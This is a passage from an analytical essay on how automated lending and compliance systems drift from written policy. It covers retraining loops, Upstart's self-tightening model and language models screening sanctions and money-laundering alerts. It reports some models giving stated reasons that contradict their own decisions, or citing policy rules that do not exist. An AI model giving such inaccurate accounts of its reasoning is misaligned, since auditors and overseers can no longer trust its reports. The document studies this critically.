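These checks protect the accuracy of the predictions, but the criteria can change without affecting that accuracy. Suppose the bank replaced model A with model B. Model B would pass revalidation because the default rates among the people it approves and refuses would match model A's. Yet the bank would now refuse 100 applicants it used to approve. The four conditions don't require anyone to look at those applicants or explain why card balances now matter more than job tenure.

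Many lenders may not have to meet the definition. Meeting it only allows a lender to count the applicant's age in the score, according to BankersOnline's *Validating a Credit Scoring System* (2001), an answer to a banker's question on a trade website. This regulation doesn't require a lender that leaves age out to validate its scoring system. The ban on discrimination still applies, whether a person or a scoring system makes the decision.

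### How automated lenders compare with human ones

Several studies suggest that automation can bring decisions closer to the written norm than loan officers' discretion did.

The Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic support for small firms, offered an unusually good test. Private lenders issued the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and set their size at two and a half months' payroll. Lenders therefore had no reason to predict who would repay, but they had far more applications than they could process and had to choose which firms to serve first. The statute included a non-binding request to prioritize disadvantaged owners.

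*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated their processing during the programme with 3,941 that did not. The researchers inferred most owners' race from names and locations. Before automation, Black-owned firms received 4.4% of the loans at the 20 banks. Automation raised that share by 6 percentage points relative to the other banks. Some of the increase arose because software made small loans worthwhile and reached firms in areas with few branches, but 4.3 points remained after adjusting for the firms' size, location and other characteristics. The two groups of banks had followed similar trends before the switch, which makes it less likely that the 20 were already changing for some other reason.

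To test whether Black owners had simply started applying to more automated lenders, the researchers used about 280,000 completed applications that Lendio, an online loan marketplace, had distributed among lenders almost at random. They found no racial gap in who got a loan at fintech lenders, which process loans almost entirely by software. At conventional lenders, Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one. A Black-owned firm whose application went to a conventional lender was also 5.8 percentage points more likely to get no loan from any lender in the programme.

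Automation also had a larger effect in places with more racial animus, which the researchers measured partly by racist Google searches. Coglianese's complaint about "slippage and shirking" by officials seems justified here. But the software checked payroll documents and eligibility, much as the procurement platform checks the cleaning firm's certificates. It had no default risk to predict, so the result supports automating the paperwork but does not show what happens when a lender uses a learned score.

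Bhutta and colleagues studied learned scores directly, using confidential records of nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 that lenders had run through DU or one of two similar government-backed systems. None of these systems can use race or neighbourhood. Lenders rejected 18% of Black applicants, a rate about 9 percentage points higher than for White applicants. Among applicants with the same recommendation from the software, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points once the researchers also adjusted for credit score, debts, down payment, lender and other factors. A comparable study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points.

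Even the 2 points may overstate how often lenders treated equally risky applicants differently. The software was 1.5 points less likely to approve Black applicants than White applicants with the same characteristics in the researchers' data. Since the software cannot use race, the two groups must have differed in something it considers but the data leave out, such as savings. The gap was also close to zero at the least strict lenders. Still, among applicants with the same recorded risk factors, lenders were more likely to override the software to reject minority applicants and to approve White applicants.

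This result gives automation only limited support. Bhutta and colleagues credit the improvement since the 1990s to lenders' better compliance with fair-lending law, and they found no clear sign that fintech lenders did better than others. They also calculate that if every lender had followed the software, the gap between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 points, because Black applicants had average credit scores about 40 points lower and higher debts relative to income. The software treated similar applicants the same way, which satisfies one reading of "do not discriminate". Under another reading, reflected in the effects test, a lender must also justify a practice that produces such unequal results. A policy that contains only those three words does not specify which reading applies.

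The evidence on interest rates is mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared borrowers who posed the same credit risk on mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Latino and Black borrowers paid higher rates, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. The gap at fintech lenders was about as large as elsewhere on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinance loans in 2018 and 2019.

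*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 working paper by the same team (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues), found no discrimination by fintech lenders in approvals. That result deserves less weight than the one on prices, since Bhutta and colleagues point out that the paper's 2022 version estimates gaps in rejections without adjusting for credit scores.

Software that isn't given borrowers' race could still charge Black borrowers more if lenders set it to maximise profit and it charges more to people who seem unlikely to compare offers. Coglianese and Lehr found it reassuring that an algorithm optimises only for the goal its users specify. In this case the goal would be the problem, and better predictions of who compares offers would make it worse.

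### Evidence from earlier versions

All of these studies examined particular software in particular years. When the applicants in Bhutta and colleagues' study sought mortgages, DU did not consider rent payments, and borrowers needed a credit score of at least 620 to be assessed. Fannie Mae has since added rent history, released a new version and dropped the minimum score, so a finding that the old version treated people fairly doesn't show that the new one does.

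Some of the evidence carries over. A ban on using race or neighbourhood lasts as long as the people in charge keep it, and software that checks payroll documents will treat identical paperwork alike until someone rewrites it. The weights in a learned model are less likely to stay the same. Without breaking the ban, a later version could rely more heavily on a permitted input that correlates with race.

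Human lenders change too, and nobody can rerun a loan officer's decisions from 2019. Supporters of automation can fairly reply that the mortgage records let researchers repeat the comparison for each new version. The research has been slow so far. Bhutta and colleagues published their working paper in March 2024, more than four years after the last applications in their data, and Fannie Mae announced another version of DU later that year.

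## How retraining moves the criteria

When the nurse's bank refits its model each quarter, the only new input is the loan data. If the new loans differ from the older ones, the model's weights change even though the credit policy stays the same. The loans may differ because the economy changed, because the bank's own refusals removed some people from the data, because its predictions affected whether borrowers repaid, or because applicants learned what raises their scores.

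### The world changes

A changing economy is the best reason to retrain. If employers in the region began to lay off their newest staff first, defaults among borrowers with less than a year in their job might rise from 9% to 14%. A retrained model would then count short tenure more heavily against applicants, which serves the norm of lending only to people likely to repay. But the nurse would lose her loan too, even though her hospital is short of staff and is laying off nobody. The model has no input for conditions at her hospital, so it would treat her like everyone else who recently changed jobs.

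Such a change is hard to tell from chance. If the true risk stays at 8%, the default rate observed among 500 borrowers will fall between about 5.6% and 10.4% only 95% of the time. The data also arrive late, because the bank defines default over two years and has complete records only for loans at least that old. It could react sooner by using early signs, such as missed payments in the first three months, but those predict eventual default less reliably. A lender therefore has to choose between a model that responds slowly to real changes and one that also responds to noise.

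### The lender sees only its own approvals

A bank has every applicant's income and card balances, but it has the label, "repaid" or "defaulted", only for those it approved, because only they had a loan to repay. This gap in the data is called selective labels.

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose predicted default risk is above 10%. It has made 100 loans to people who recently became self-employed, and 12 of them defaulted. The model predicts a 12% risk for the group, so the bank stops lending to it. The group's true default rate is 8%, and the bank had bad luck, since about one such group in ten would have 12 or more defaults by chance. Because the bank now makes no new loans to these people, every later refitting uses the same 12 defaults in 100 loans.

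Chance errors in the other direction get corrected. If the true default rate is 12% but only eight of the first 100 borrowers default, the bank goes on lending, more borrowers default and the estimate rises. Over many retrainings, the bank therefore discovers which approvals were mistakes but goes on refusing people it should have approved. Testing the model on loans that the analysts left out of the training data doesn't reveal the problem, because the bank approved those loans too.

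In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used a deliberately extreme example to prove that retraining can move a lending model as far as possible from its best setting. In their example, every applicant would repay. The model has one input, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The score is the input times a weight between zero and some maximum, and the lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best weight would be zero and everyone would get a loan. But a lender that starts with any positive weight approves only the 10% with an input of +1, sees all of them repay, and takes this as evidence that a high input predicts repayment. The next refitting pushes the weight to its maximum. The economy is constant and nobody reacts to the score, so the lender's own refusals cause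 the whole error.

The bank can fill the gap by approving, at random, a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it makes 50 trial loans a year to the newly self-employed and 8% of them default, it adds four defaults a year to its records:

| | Loans | Defaults | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 100 | 12 | 12.0% |
| After one year | 150 | 16 | 10.7% |
| After two years | 200 | 20 | 10.0% |
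| After three years | 250 | 24 | 9.6% |

After two years the group is no longer above the limit, and after three it is below it. Real defaults would not be exactly four every year, so the trial could take longer or mislead the bank again. The bank also has to choose applicants at random. If loan officers pick the most promising ones, the bank learns only how those applicants repay.

The trial need not be expensive. If the lender earns 600 euros on a repaid loan and loses 5,400 on a default, as before, 50 loans with a true default rate of 8% bring in an average of 6,000 euros a year. If the old estimate of 12% was right, they lose an average of 6,000. Some of the cost falls on borrowers, since those who default are left with a debt they would have avoided if the lender had followed the model. A credit committee can weigh these costs, and it must order the trial itself, because refitting a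 model on past loans will never lead to one.

Valdrighi and colleagues offer a mathematical alternative. For each refused applicant, their method uses the records of similar people who got loans to work out a range for the chance of repayment. It then fits the model to the worst case in that range. This limits how far the model can be from one fitted to complete data, and the limit can be calculated. But the range depends on how sharply the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants, and a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn that from its approved applicants alone. In one test the researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need some trial loans.

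### Predictions change the outcomes

A bank that predicts a higher risk of default usually charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the payments harder to meet, which raises the risk. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues opened *Performative Prediction* (2020) with this example of what they called performative predictions, which change the outcomes they aim to predict.

To see what retraining does in such a case, assume that one group's true default rate depends on the prediction as follows:

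true default rate = 0.05 + 0.6 × predicted default rate

Even at the lowest interest rate, 5% of the group would default, and the second term adds the effect of a higher rate. The written rule is still to refuse anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. The bank starts with a prediction of 5% and refits it to its latest loans each time.

| | Predicted default | Decision | Default rate that results |
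|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5.0% | Approve | 8.0% |
| After the first retraining | 8.0% | Approve | 9.8% |
| After the second retraining | 9.8% | Approve | 10.9% |
| After the third retraining | 10.9% | Refuse | No new loans |

Nobody changed the rule, and each retraining correctly matched the prediction to the latest loans. If the bank had kept lending, the estimate would have risen gradually towards 12.5%, the only value at which the prediction and the outcome agree. But the bank has stopped lending to the group, so it receives no new repayment data and the estimate stays at 10.9%.

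Trial loans would not help if the bank priced them with the same model. At the interest rate for a predicted risk of 10.9%, about 11.5% of the group would default, so the refusal would appear correct. Yet at the rate the bank first charged, only 8% defaulted, which is within the 10% limit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests predicting each borrower's risk at a given interest rate as a possible solution. The credit committee would then have to decide which interest rate to use when applying the limit, because its policy doesn't mention one.

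### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues describe the process in general terms. Let θ stand for the model's weights, *z* for one applicant's data and outcome, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that outcome. *D*(θ) is the distribution of applicants and outcomes that results when the lender uses the model θ. Each retraining finds the weights that would have worked best on the data the previous model produced:

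θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over *z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. In the lending example, the stable point is the prediction of 12.5%.

Retraining is guaranteed to converge to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here, a small change in the model can shift the population's distribution by at most ε times the size of that change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply errors grow as the weights move away from the best ones. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the weights change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.6, so the gap shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to 4.5, then 2.7, then 1.6.

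If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A lender's cut-off can produce a similar jump, since a tiny change in the score can turn an approval into a refusal. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that such jumps can break the condition. The theorem also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome, so it doesn't predict the refusal at 10.9%.

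A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. At the stable point of 12.5%, the average squared error in the lending example is 0.109. If the bank predicted 0% for the whole group and charged accordingly, 5% would default, and the average error would fall to 0.05 because there would be fewer defaults. Repeated retraining never finds this model, because on any given set of loans, a prediction that matches the observed default rate has a lower error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the best one are close together when people react weakly enough to predictions and the loss meets some other conditions.

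The result therefore depends heavily on the strength of the reaction, and the 0.6 in the example is invented. At 0.2, the estimate would settle at 6.25% and the group would keep getting loans. Outside influences can also weaken the loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to populations where part of the data reacts to the model and part changes for other reasons. If half of the borrowers defaulted at a constant 5% whatever the bank predicted, and the other half still reacted at 0.6, the estimate would settle at about 7.1%. But if the outside part keeps changing, the stable point moves too, and retraining has to follow it.

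Real lenders also work with limited samples. An error in one model affects which data the lender collects next, so it carries over into the next model. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, showed that the usual margins of error can then be much too narrow, because they reflect only chance variation in the latest batch of data. They tested this on artificial data, a partly simulated education programme and a system that routes questions between language models, but not on lending.

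### Applicants adapt to the score

The nurse's neighbour hears that low card balances help an applicant's score. A week before applying for a loan, he borrows from his brother to pay off his cards, which raises his score without making him more likely to repay. Once the loan comes through, he runs the balance up again.

Suppose the bank's earlier Model B judges 1,000 applicants only by their card balances. Of the 800 with low balances, 30 would default, or 3.75%. Now suppose 100 of the 200 applicants with high balances hide them, and 20 of those 100 would default. The low-balance group grows to 900 with 50 defaulters, or 5.6%, so a low balance is now weaker evidence that an applicant will repay. When the bank refits a model that also uses job tenure, the model is likely to put less weight on balances and more on tenure, and the nurse may lose her loan because other people hid their balances.

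In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, applicants could change some inputs, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. They shifted each input they controlled in proportion to the weight the model gave it. The researchers assumed that these changes didn't affect the applicants' chance of default. They treat such behaviour as a special case of performative prediction. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), other models of adaptation start from what applicants want, whereas performative prediction assumes only that the data change smoothly as the model changes.

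Kehrenberg and colleagues consider adaptation harder to fix than the effect of interest rates. The bank knows what rate it charged and can include it in the model, but it can't see that the neighbour's brother lent him the money. Some adaptation is also welcome. A borrower who reads that card debt counts against her and pays it off for good has become a safer borrower and so better meets the norm, but her record may look exactly like the neighbour's when she applies.

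When people game a model, retraining makes it rely more on inputs that they can't easily change. Those inputs aren't necessarily closer to the norm. How long ago someone first borrowed is hard to fake, for example, but it depends heavily on age, so relying on it penalises young people who have always paid on time.

### Evidence from simulated lending

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated these loops over 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants in each, starting from real credit-score data. The lender that retrained only on its approved loans ended up further from the stable model than the one that used the researchers' worst-case method. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. Their lender approved anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, which is far more lenient than the nurse's bank.

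Lee and Zrnic used records of 30,000 credit card customers and had some of the population adapt to the score. As the rest of the population grew as a share of the total, retraining did worse if those people changed at random in every round and better if they stayed the same. Retraining on the latest data thus works well when change is slow or mild, but badly when it is unpredictable.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated 768 combinations of lending policies and assumptions about how credit scores respond to repayment and default. In about 45% of them, the gap in approval rates between White and Black applicants grew by more than 5% on average. The lender's policy mattered most. The gap grew less under a policy that maximised the lender's expected gain than under one meant to give applicants who would repay an equal chance of approval in both groups. A rule that makes lending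 fairer at first can therefore make it less fair later, if its extra approvals lead to defaults that lower people's scores.

The 45% is a share of the combinations the researchers chose to run, so it doesn't estimate how many lenders have the problem. In all three studies, the researchers also wrote the rules for how borrowers react. The simulations show that the loops can arise under those rules, but not how common they are in real lending. Measuring that would require a lender's records, ideally including some randomly assigned approvals and interest rates.

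### Upstart's model tightens by itself

Upstart, an online lending marketplace, has publicly described how its model changed its decisions over a few months. Its models assess borrowers for more than 100 American banks and credit unions, and 91% of its loans go through without any human involvement on its side. In the third quarter of 2025, applications rose by more than 30% to over two million, but the conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

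Upstart (2025) defines the conversion rate as the number of loans divided by the number of genuine requests for a rate. It falls when the model refuses more people or when applicants turn down more expensive offers. At the earlier conversion rate, the same number of requests would have led to nearly 70,000 more loans. Factors other than the model caused some of that shortfall. A change in how Upstart counts home loans could explain up to half a percentage point of the fall in the conversion rate, and its marketing had brought in people who were somewhat less likely to qualify.

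Upstart designs its models to respond quickly to recent repayment patterns. During July and August, the company's index of economic risk rose. Borrowers were also repaying early more often, which left less interest to cover losses. The models approved fewer people, raised interest rates and offered some borrowers smaller loans. The index then fell. Dave Girouard, the chief executive, told analysts that the model was "maybe overreacting", although he preferred that to a model that reacts too little.

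Paul Gu, Upstart's chief technology officer, attributed part of the model's reaction to sampling error, since even the company's large data set is a small sample of the whole economy. His team found ways to cut this error by about half and expected unwanted monthly swings in conversion to fall by about as much. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that the shares fell 14.8% and that an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation "confusing".

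There is a good case that the tightening was drift. Some people whom the model refused in August would probably have got a loan in June, with the same finances and under the same norm. According to Gu, part of the difference was noise, which is no reason to refuse anyone. Management also seems not to have intended to intervene in individual decisions. Girouard said "the model is always right" and "we don't overrule the model."

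There is also a strong case that Upstart's managers remained in control of the model's criteria. They had chosen a model that tightens when risks appear to rise, and Girouard called its caution "a feature, not a bug". Loan performance remained on target. Within a few months, the managers had noticed that the model's response was too strong, traced part of it to measurement error and changed the calibration. Gu said they were "knowingly making a choice with our model" to be more conservative early in the quarter. If he meant that someone reviewed the tighter criteria at the time and accepted them, the tightening was authorised.

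His remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of the call, in which both men described a model reacting to signals by itself. Approving a model's responsiveness in advance also does not mean accepting particular criteria, just as approving a retraining schedule does not. Most plausibly, the tightening was largely drift and the recalibration was an authorised correction. The correction applied to later applicants and did not help those who had already gone without a loan.

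Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed on behalf of Upstart's investors, cites Gu's word "knowingly." The investors allege that Upstart misled them about its Model 22. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) counted at least two such suits by April. Applicants exert no similar pressure, and they would have trouble finding out that the model's behavior had changed that summer.

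It is unclear how well the recalibration worked. Upstart reported a conversion rate of 19.4% for the fourth quarter, but it had also revised the definition, so the figure can't be compared with 20.6%. By then the company had also introduced Models 24 and 25, MarketBeat reported.

The episode partly supports the view that accountable people notice departures and correct them. However, the signal was unusually clear, because Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees and tens of thousands of missing loans were hard to overlook. If the model had swapped one group of applicants for another of the same size, as in the move from model A to model B, the conversion rate and revenue could have stayed the same.

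### Limits on what retraining can change

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the model. The bank keeps using one version, trains its successor separately, and switches only after someone has reviewed and approved the new version. This prevents the weights from changing unnoticed, but conditions outside the model can still change. In the interest-rate example, a bank that froze its model at a prediction of 5% would keep charging too little to a group that defaults at 8%. Freezing also gives applicants more time to learn how to game the model. It therefore works only if the bank replaces the model often enough and reviews each replacement thoroughly.

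Reviewers need to know which decisions a new version would change, so the bank can keep a fixed set of real or invented applications and run every version on them. The bank does not need to know the right decision in each case, because the purpose is to find the applicants whose outcome changes and ask why. If the bank had done this before replacing model A with model B, it would have found 200 changed decisions in 1,000. The set could include the nurse's application. The same test can reveal that a vendor has changed its model without telling the bank. It covers only the kinds of applicants in the set, so the bank has to add new ones as its customers change.

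Analysts can also restrict the direction of an input's effect. For instance, if longer job tenure can never count against an applicant, the bank cannot refuse someone for staying with her employer too long. This does not restrict the size of the effect. The two weights on short tenure considered earlier, 0.7 and 0.9, both satisfy the restriction, but the nurse gets the loan only with 0.7.

The bank could also require a review whenever a weight differs by more than 0.1 from its value in the last version that a person reviewed. If the bank compared each version only with the one before, a weight could go from 0.7 to 0.8 in one quarter and to 0.9 in the next without anyone looking at it.

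A lender can combine these limits in a plan that accountable people approve in advance, and the EU's AI Act gives such plans legal effect. Under Article 43(4), high-risk systems, which include most software that scores individuals' creditworthiness, need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the assessment themselves.

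The protection depends on how narrowly the provider describes those changes. If the description "quarterly refitting on recent loans" counted as specific enough, it would cover every step that raised the borrower's estimate from 5% to 10.9%. A narrower plan might let the bank refit without review as long as no more than 1% of the fixed test cases change outcome and no group's refusal rate rises by more than two percentage points. Under that plan, someone would have had to look at the group facing refusal before the third retraining could take effect.

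## Language models that apply a written policy

A scoring model learns its criteria from the bank's past loans, so retraining changes them. A bank can try to take the criteria from its written policy instead by using a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing to read and produce text. The software sends the model the whole policy with each customer's file, and the model returns a decision and its reasons. The analyst who reviews the importer's payment does much the same, checking the payment against the policy.

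The design seems to favour the view that written rules keep the model tied to human norms. If the compliance department changes a sentence in the policy, the model receives the new sentence with every later case, and nobody has to refit the model. The bank's own refusals cannot distort the criteria, because the model doesn't learn from them. A programmer doesn't have to settle every question in advance, as when coding a statute, because the model can apply a phrase such as "clear evidence" to the facts of each file. A reviewer can also compare the model's stated reasons with the policy.

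However, a language model also has weights, far more than a scoring model has, and they determine how it interprets the policy. A written policy keeps the model tied to human norms only if the text determines most of the decision and the weights have little influence. One way to test this is to give several models the same policy and cases and compare their decisions.

### A sanctions policy of 291 words

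Banks screen customers against sanctions lists much as they screen the importer's payment. A name search raises alerts, and an analyst clears each one or escalates it to an investigator. Almost all alerts are false, but clearing a listed person by mistake is a sanctions breach. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested whether language models could make the analyst's decision.

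The experiment's 291-word policy allows the analyst to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is not the person on the list. A date of birth is clear evidence if it conflicts with every date on the list entry, but small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month or one wrong digit in the day, don't count as conflicts. A name is clear evidence if it is a different name, not another spelling, transliteration or word order of the same one.

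Huyut created 12,200 artificial customer records. In 1,200 of them, the customer was a person on the British or EU sanctions lists, named as a Turkish bank might record them, and half of these records had a slightly different date of birth. The other 11,000 customers were innocent, and included namesakes of listed people with quite different dates of birth, people with a listed person's date of birth and a similar but different family name, and a general population.

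Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, judged the alerts. Turkish banks must keep their main systems in the country, so in practice they need such models. Huyut also wrote the policy's date clause as an ordinary program. This coded rule cleared an alert if the dates conflicted and escalated it otherwise, because a program that only measures how similar two names look can't distinguish a new spelling from a new name.

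The table shows how many innocent customers each method escalated and, among listed persons who had raised an alert, what share it cleared by mistake. The last column leaves out 21 customers whom Huyut had built wrongly.

| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed persons missed | Listed persons missed, without the 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate every alert | 135.5 | 0% | 0% |
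| Coded rule | 24.4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The models saved investigators a lot of work, nearly all of it on customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different family name. The coded rule always escalated these customers. Gemma correctly classified most of the names as different and escalated seven innocent customers in total, compared with 298 for the rule.

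### The error that reversed the safety result

Before running the models, Huyut registered a safety test. A model would pass if, allowing for chance, its miss rate for listed persons was at most two percentage points higher than the coded rule's. All three models passed. But the rule itself missed 1.8% of the listed persons, when it should have missed none, because Huyut had meant to create every listed customer with a date that the policy tolerates.

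Huyut traced the misses to the program that generated the customers. To create a small discrepancy, it sometimes changed one digit of the day of birth. If the result fell outside 1 to 28, the program replaced it with 18. A person on the list born on 30 May could therefore become a customer born on 18 May, which is a conflict under the policy. The coded rule correctly cleared such customers, but the test counted each one as a miss. The models escalated nearly all of them, against the policy, and the test counted those escalations as correct.

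With the 21 customers excluded, the rule missed nobody and no model passed. The models' miss rates were 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than the rule's, and the true differences could plausibly be as large as 2.5 to 3.2 points. Huyut did not rebuild the 21 customers and rerun the models, so it is unknown how the models would have handled correct versions of them.

Bae's Korean study showed the danger of grading a program against its author's own answers. Huyut's answers looked safer, because a customer built from a list entry is necessarily a listed person, but a mistake in building the customers reversed the conclusion. The mistake showed up in the coded rule's score, and only because everyone could say in advance what the rule should score. Two faulty customers had already given the rule a miss rate of 1.8% in the pilot, but Huyut hadn't looked into it.

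### One policy, three sets of criteria

The models' remaining misses had different causes. DeepSeek missed 21 listed persons, and in 18 of those cases it had classified the dates as conflicting. Nearly all of its misses involved small discrepancies that the policy expressly tolerates. Gemma missed 17, mostly because it treated a changed word order or a typing error as a different name, which the policy also forbids.

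Qwen missed 24 cases. In 17 of them, it described the name as a variant and the date as compatible and then cleared the alert, although the policy requires escalation for that combination. An investigator who read only Qwen's reasons would have found nothing wrong with them.

The same 291-word policy produced three sets of working criteria. If a bank replaced DeepSeek with Gemma, different listed persons would get through even though the policy had not changed. This could happen without any retraining by the bank, either because it switched models or because its supplier updated the one it used. The change would be drift unless someone accountable had compared the two models' decisions and accepted the difference.

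Huyut proposes dividing the work between code and the model. Ordinary code would compare the dates, which it does without error, while the models misjudged them in 1% to 2% of alerts. The model would judge only the names, and the bank would escalate doubtful cases. A simple program could also compare Qwen's decisions with its findings to catch contradictions. Huyut did not test this combination, but the reasoning is sound because the model would handle only the part of the policy that is hard to code. Code needs checking too, since a second rule in the experiment, which required dates to match exactly, missed 49% of the listed people.

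Larger models, or the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, might make fewer mistakes. Real customers' names and records are messier than artificial ones, which could raise or lower the miss rates.

### Names that never reached a model

The basic name search, which ran before any model applied the policy, failed to raise an alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed persons, several times as many as any model missed. In 62 of the 83 cases, the customer's name was a Turkish spelling of a name of Arabic origin, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. The search found only 69% of customers with such spellings, although it found everyone whose name matched the list exactly.

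Under the policy, a transliteration counts as the same name. But the policy applies only to alerts, and the search raises an alert only when a similarity score reaches 85 out of 100. The search raised no alert for a customer named Abdurrahman, so the transliteration rule was never applied. A second search, which used a language-processing model to compare names across scripts, raised the share of such customers found to 74%. A compliance officer who wanted to catch more listed people would do better to improve the search than to look for the model that best applies the policy.

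### Reasons that cite rules nobody wrote

Qwen's contradictions raise a broader doubt about the reasons models give for their decisions. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) studied this problem in another compliance task, sorting alerts about possible money laundering. The model has to decide whether a pattern of payments looks harmless, needs watching or calls for an investigation, and justify its choice.

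The researchers compared three versions of such a system on simulated transactions. The simplest gave the model only the alert and some payments. The second first retrieved the relevant policy passages and customer records, and required the model to cite them by number. The third added a check on whether the cited evidence mattered, by removing a piece of it and running the case again. If that evidence had supported the decision, the model should stop citing it and adjust its reasoning or its decision.

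| Version | Policy claims with no basis in the policy | Citations that exist | Score on the removal test (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 14% | 62% | 0.39 |
| With fetched evidence | 5% | 96% | 0.57 |
| With fetched evidence and checks | 2% | 98% | 0.76 |

Supplying the policy text clearly helps. A model working from memory invented policy so often that its explanations would be useless to an auditor, and requiring it to cite numbered passages removed most of that problem. Scores on the removal test, in the last column, improved less, and even the best version fell well short of a perfect score. A program can easily verify that a cited passage exists, but a model can cite a passage accurately and still base its decision on something else.

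The effect on decisions resembled Huyut's result. A plain threshold rule caught 78% of the suspicious alerts, but only 18% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. The full system caught 75%, and 53% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. Torres and colleagues wrote the policy passages themselves, as short documents in the style of a bank's manual. A real manual, with exceptions and half-updated chapters, would probably give a model more chances to make mistakes.

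### Old law and new law

A policy also has versions, and the one in force today may not govern a payment made two years ago. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force at the time of the events usually applies, but exceptions can extend newer provisions to earlier events. Choosing the version therefore requires legal judgement as well as knowing when each one took effect.

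*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes as they stood at earlier dates. Models with web search did better in many cases than those without it, but they leaned towards the current version of the law even when the question concerned an older one. Search tools tend to return recent pages. It is less clear whether the models also have a built-in bias towards newer law, since most of the other comparisons showed no statistically significant effect and the paper describes its evidence as mixed. It recommends searching a curated collection of dated statutes and filtering by the relevant date.

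That advice is relevant to the system that Torres and colleagues built, which prioritizes the latest policy in effect and leaves out superseded ones where it can. This is sensible for a new alert, but if an auditor reran an alert from 2024, the model could receive a policy that didn't exist when the bank made its decision.

### When the policy is only a question

Huyut's policy at least defines what counts as a conflict, but some systems give the model much less guidance. For *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built a tool that searches the web for bad news about a customer. It asks a model to rate from 0 to 1 how confident it is that a page describes the right person, how negative the description is and how risky the person's activities are. Its last question to the model is, "How high-risk is doing business with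 this person, based on the context?"

People wrote these questions, and an auditor can read them, but they include almost no standard for answering them. Nothing in them specifies whether to count an acquittal, a lawsuit from 1998 or an accusation in a partisan newspaper, so the score depends on the model. For people under US sanctions, the average score was 0.86 with Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.73 with GPT-4.1 Mini. A bank that refused everyone above 0.8 could turn away different people after changing models, just as a minimum credit score of 620 means different things on different companies' scales.

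The tool did separate sanctioned people from prolific computer scientists, whom the researchers used as people unlikely to have a criminal record. The computer scientists averaged 0.03 or less. But this was an easy comparison, since a web search for a sanctioned person is likely to return news of the sanctions. People with some bad press but no sanctions are harder to score, and the three questions leave nearly all of the judgment about them to the tool.

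### Preferences for certain writers

Models can apply criteria that nobody wrote when a policy's questions are vague, and also when they respond to features of a file that the policy never mentions. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Nine models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 based on the letter alone, the CV alone or both.

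When the screening models saw only the letter, a candidate's score depended on which model had written it. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop for free, scored 0.53 points below it. Once the screening models also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

A small advantage for one candidate can still make another lose a place. The researchers gave letters by Llama to the 25 candidates whom each screening model had ranked highest on their CVs, and letters by DeepSeek V3.2 to the other 25. When everyone used the same writer, about two of the top 25 lost their places once the letters were added. In this pairing, which was the worst, about two more (1.8 on average) lost their places to weaker candidates. The screening models saw the CVs in this test, so the 1.8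 already reflects the smaller effect.

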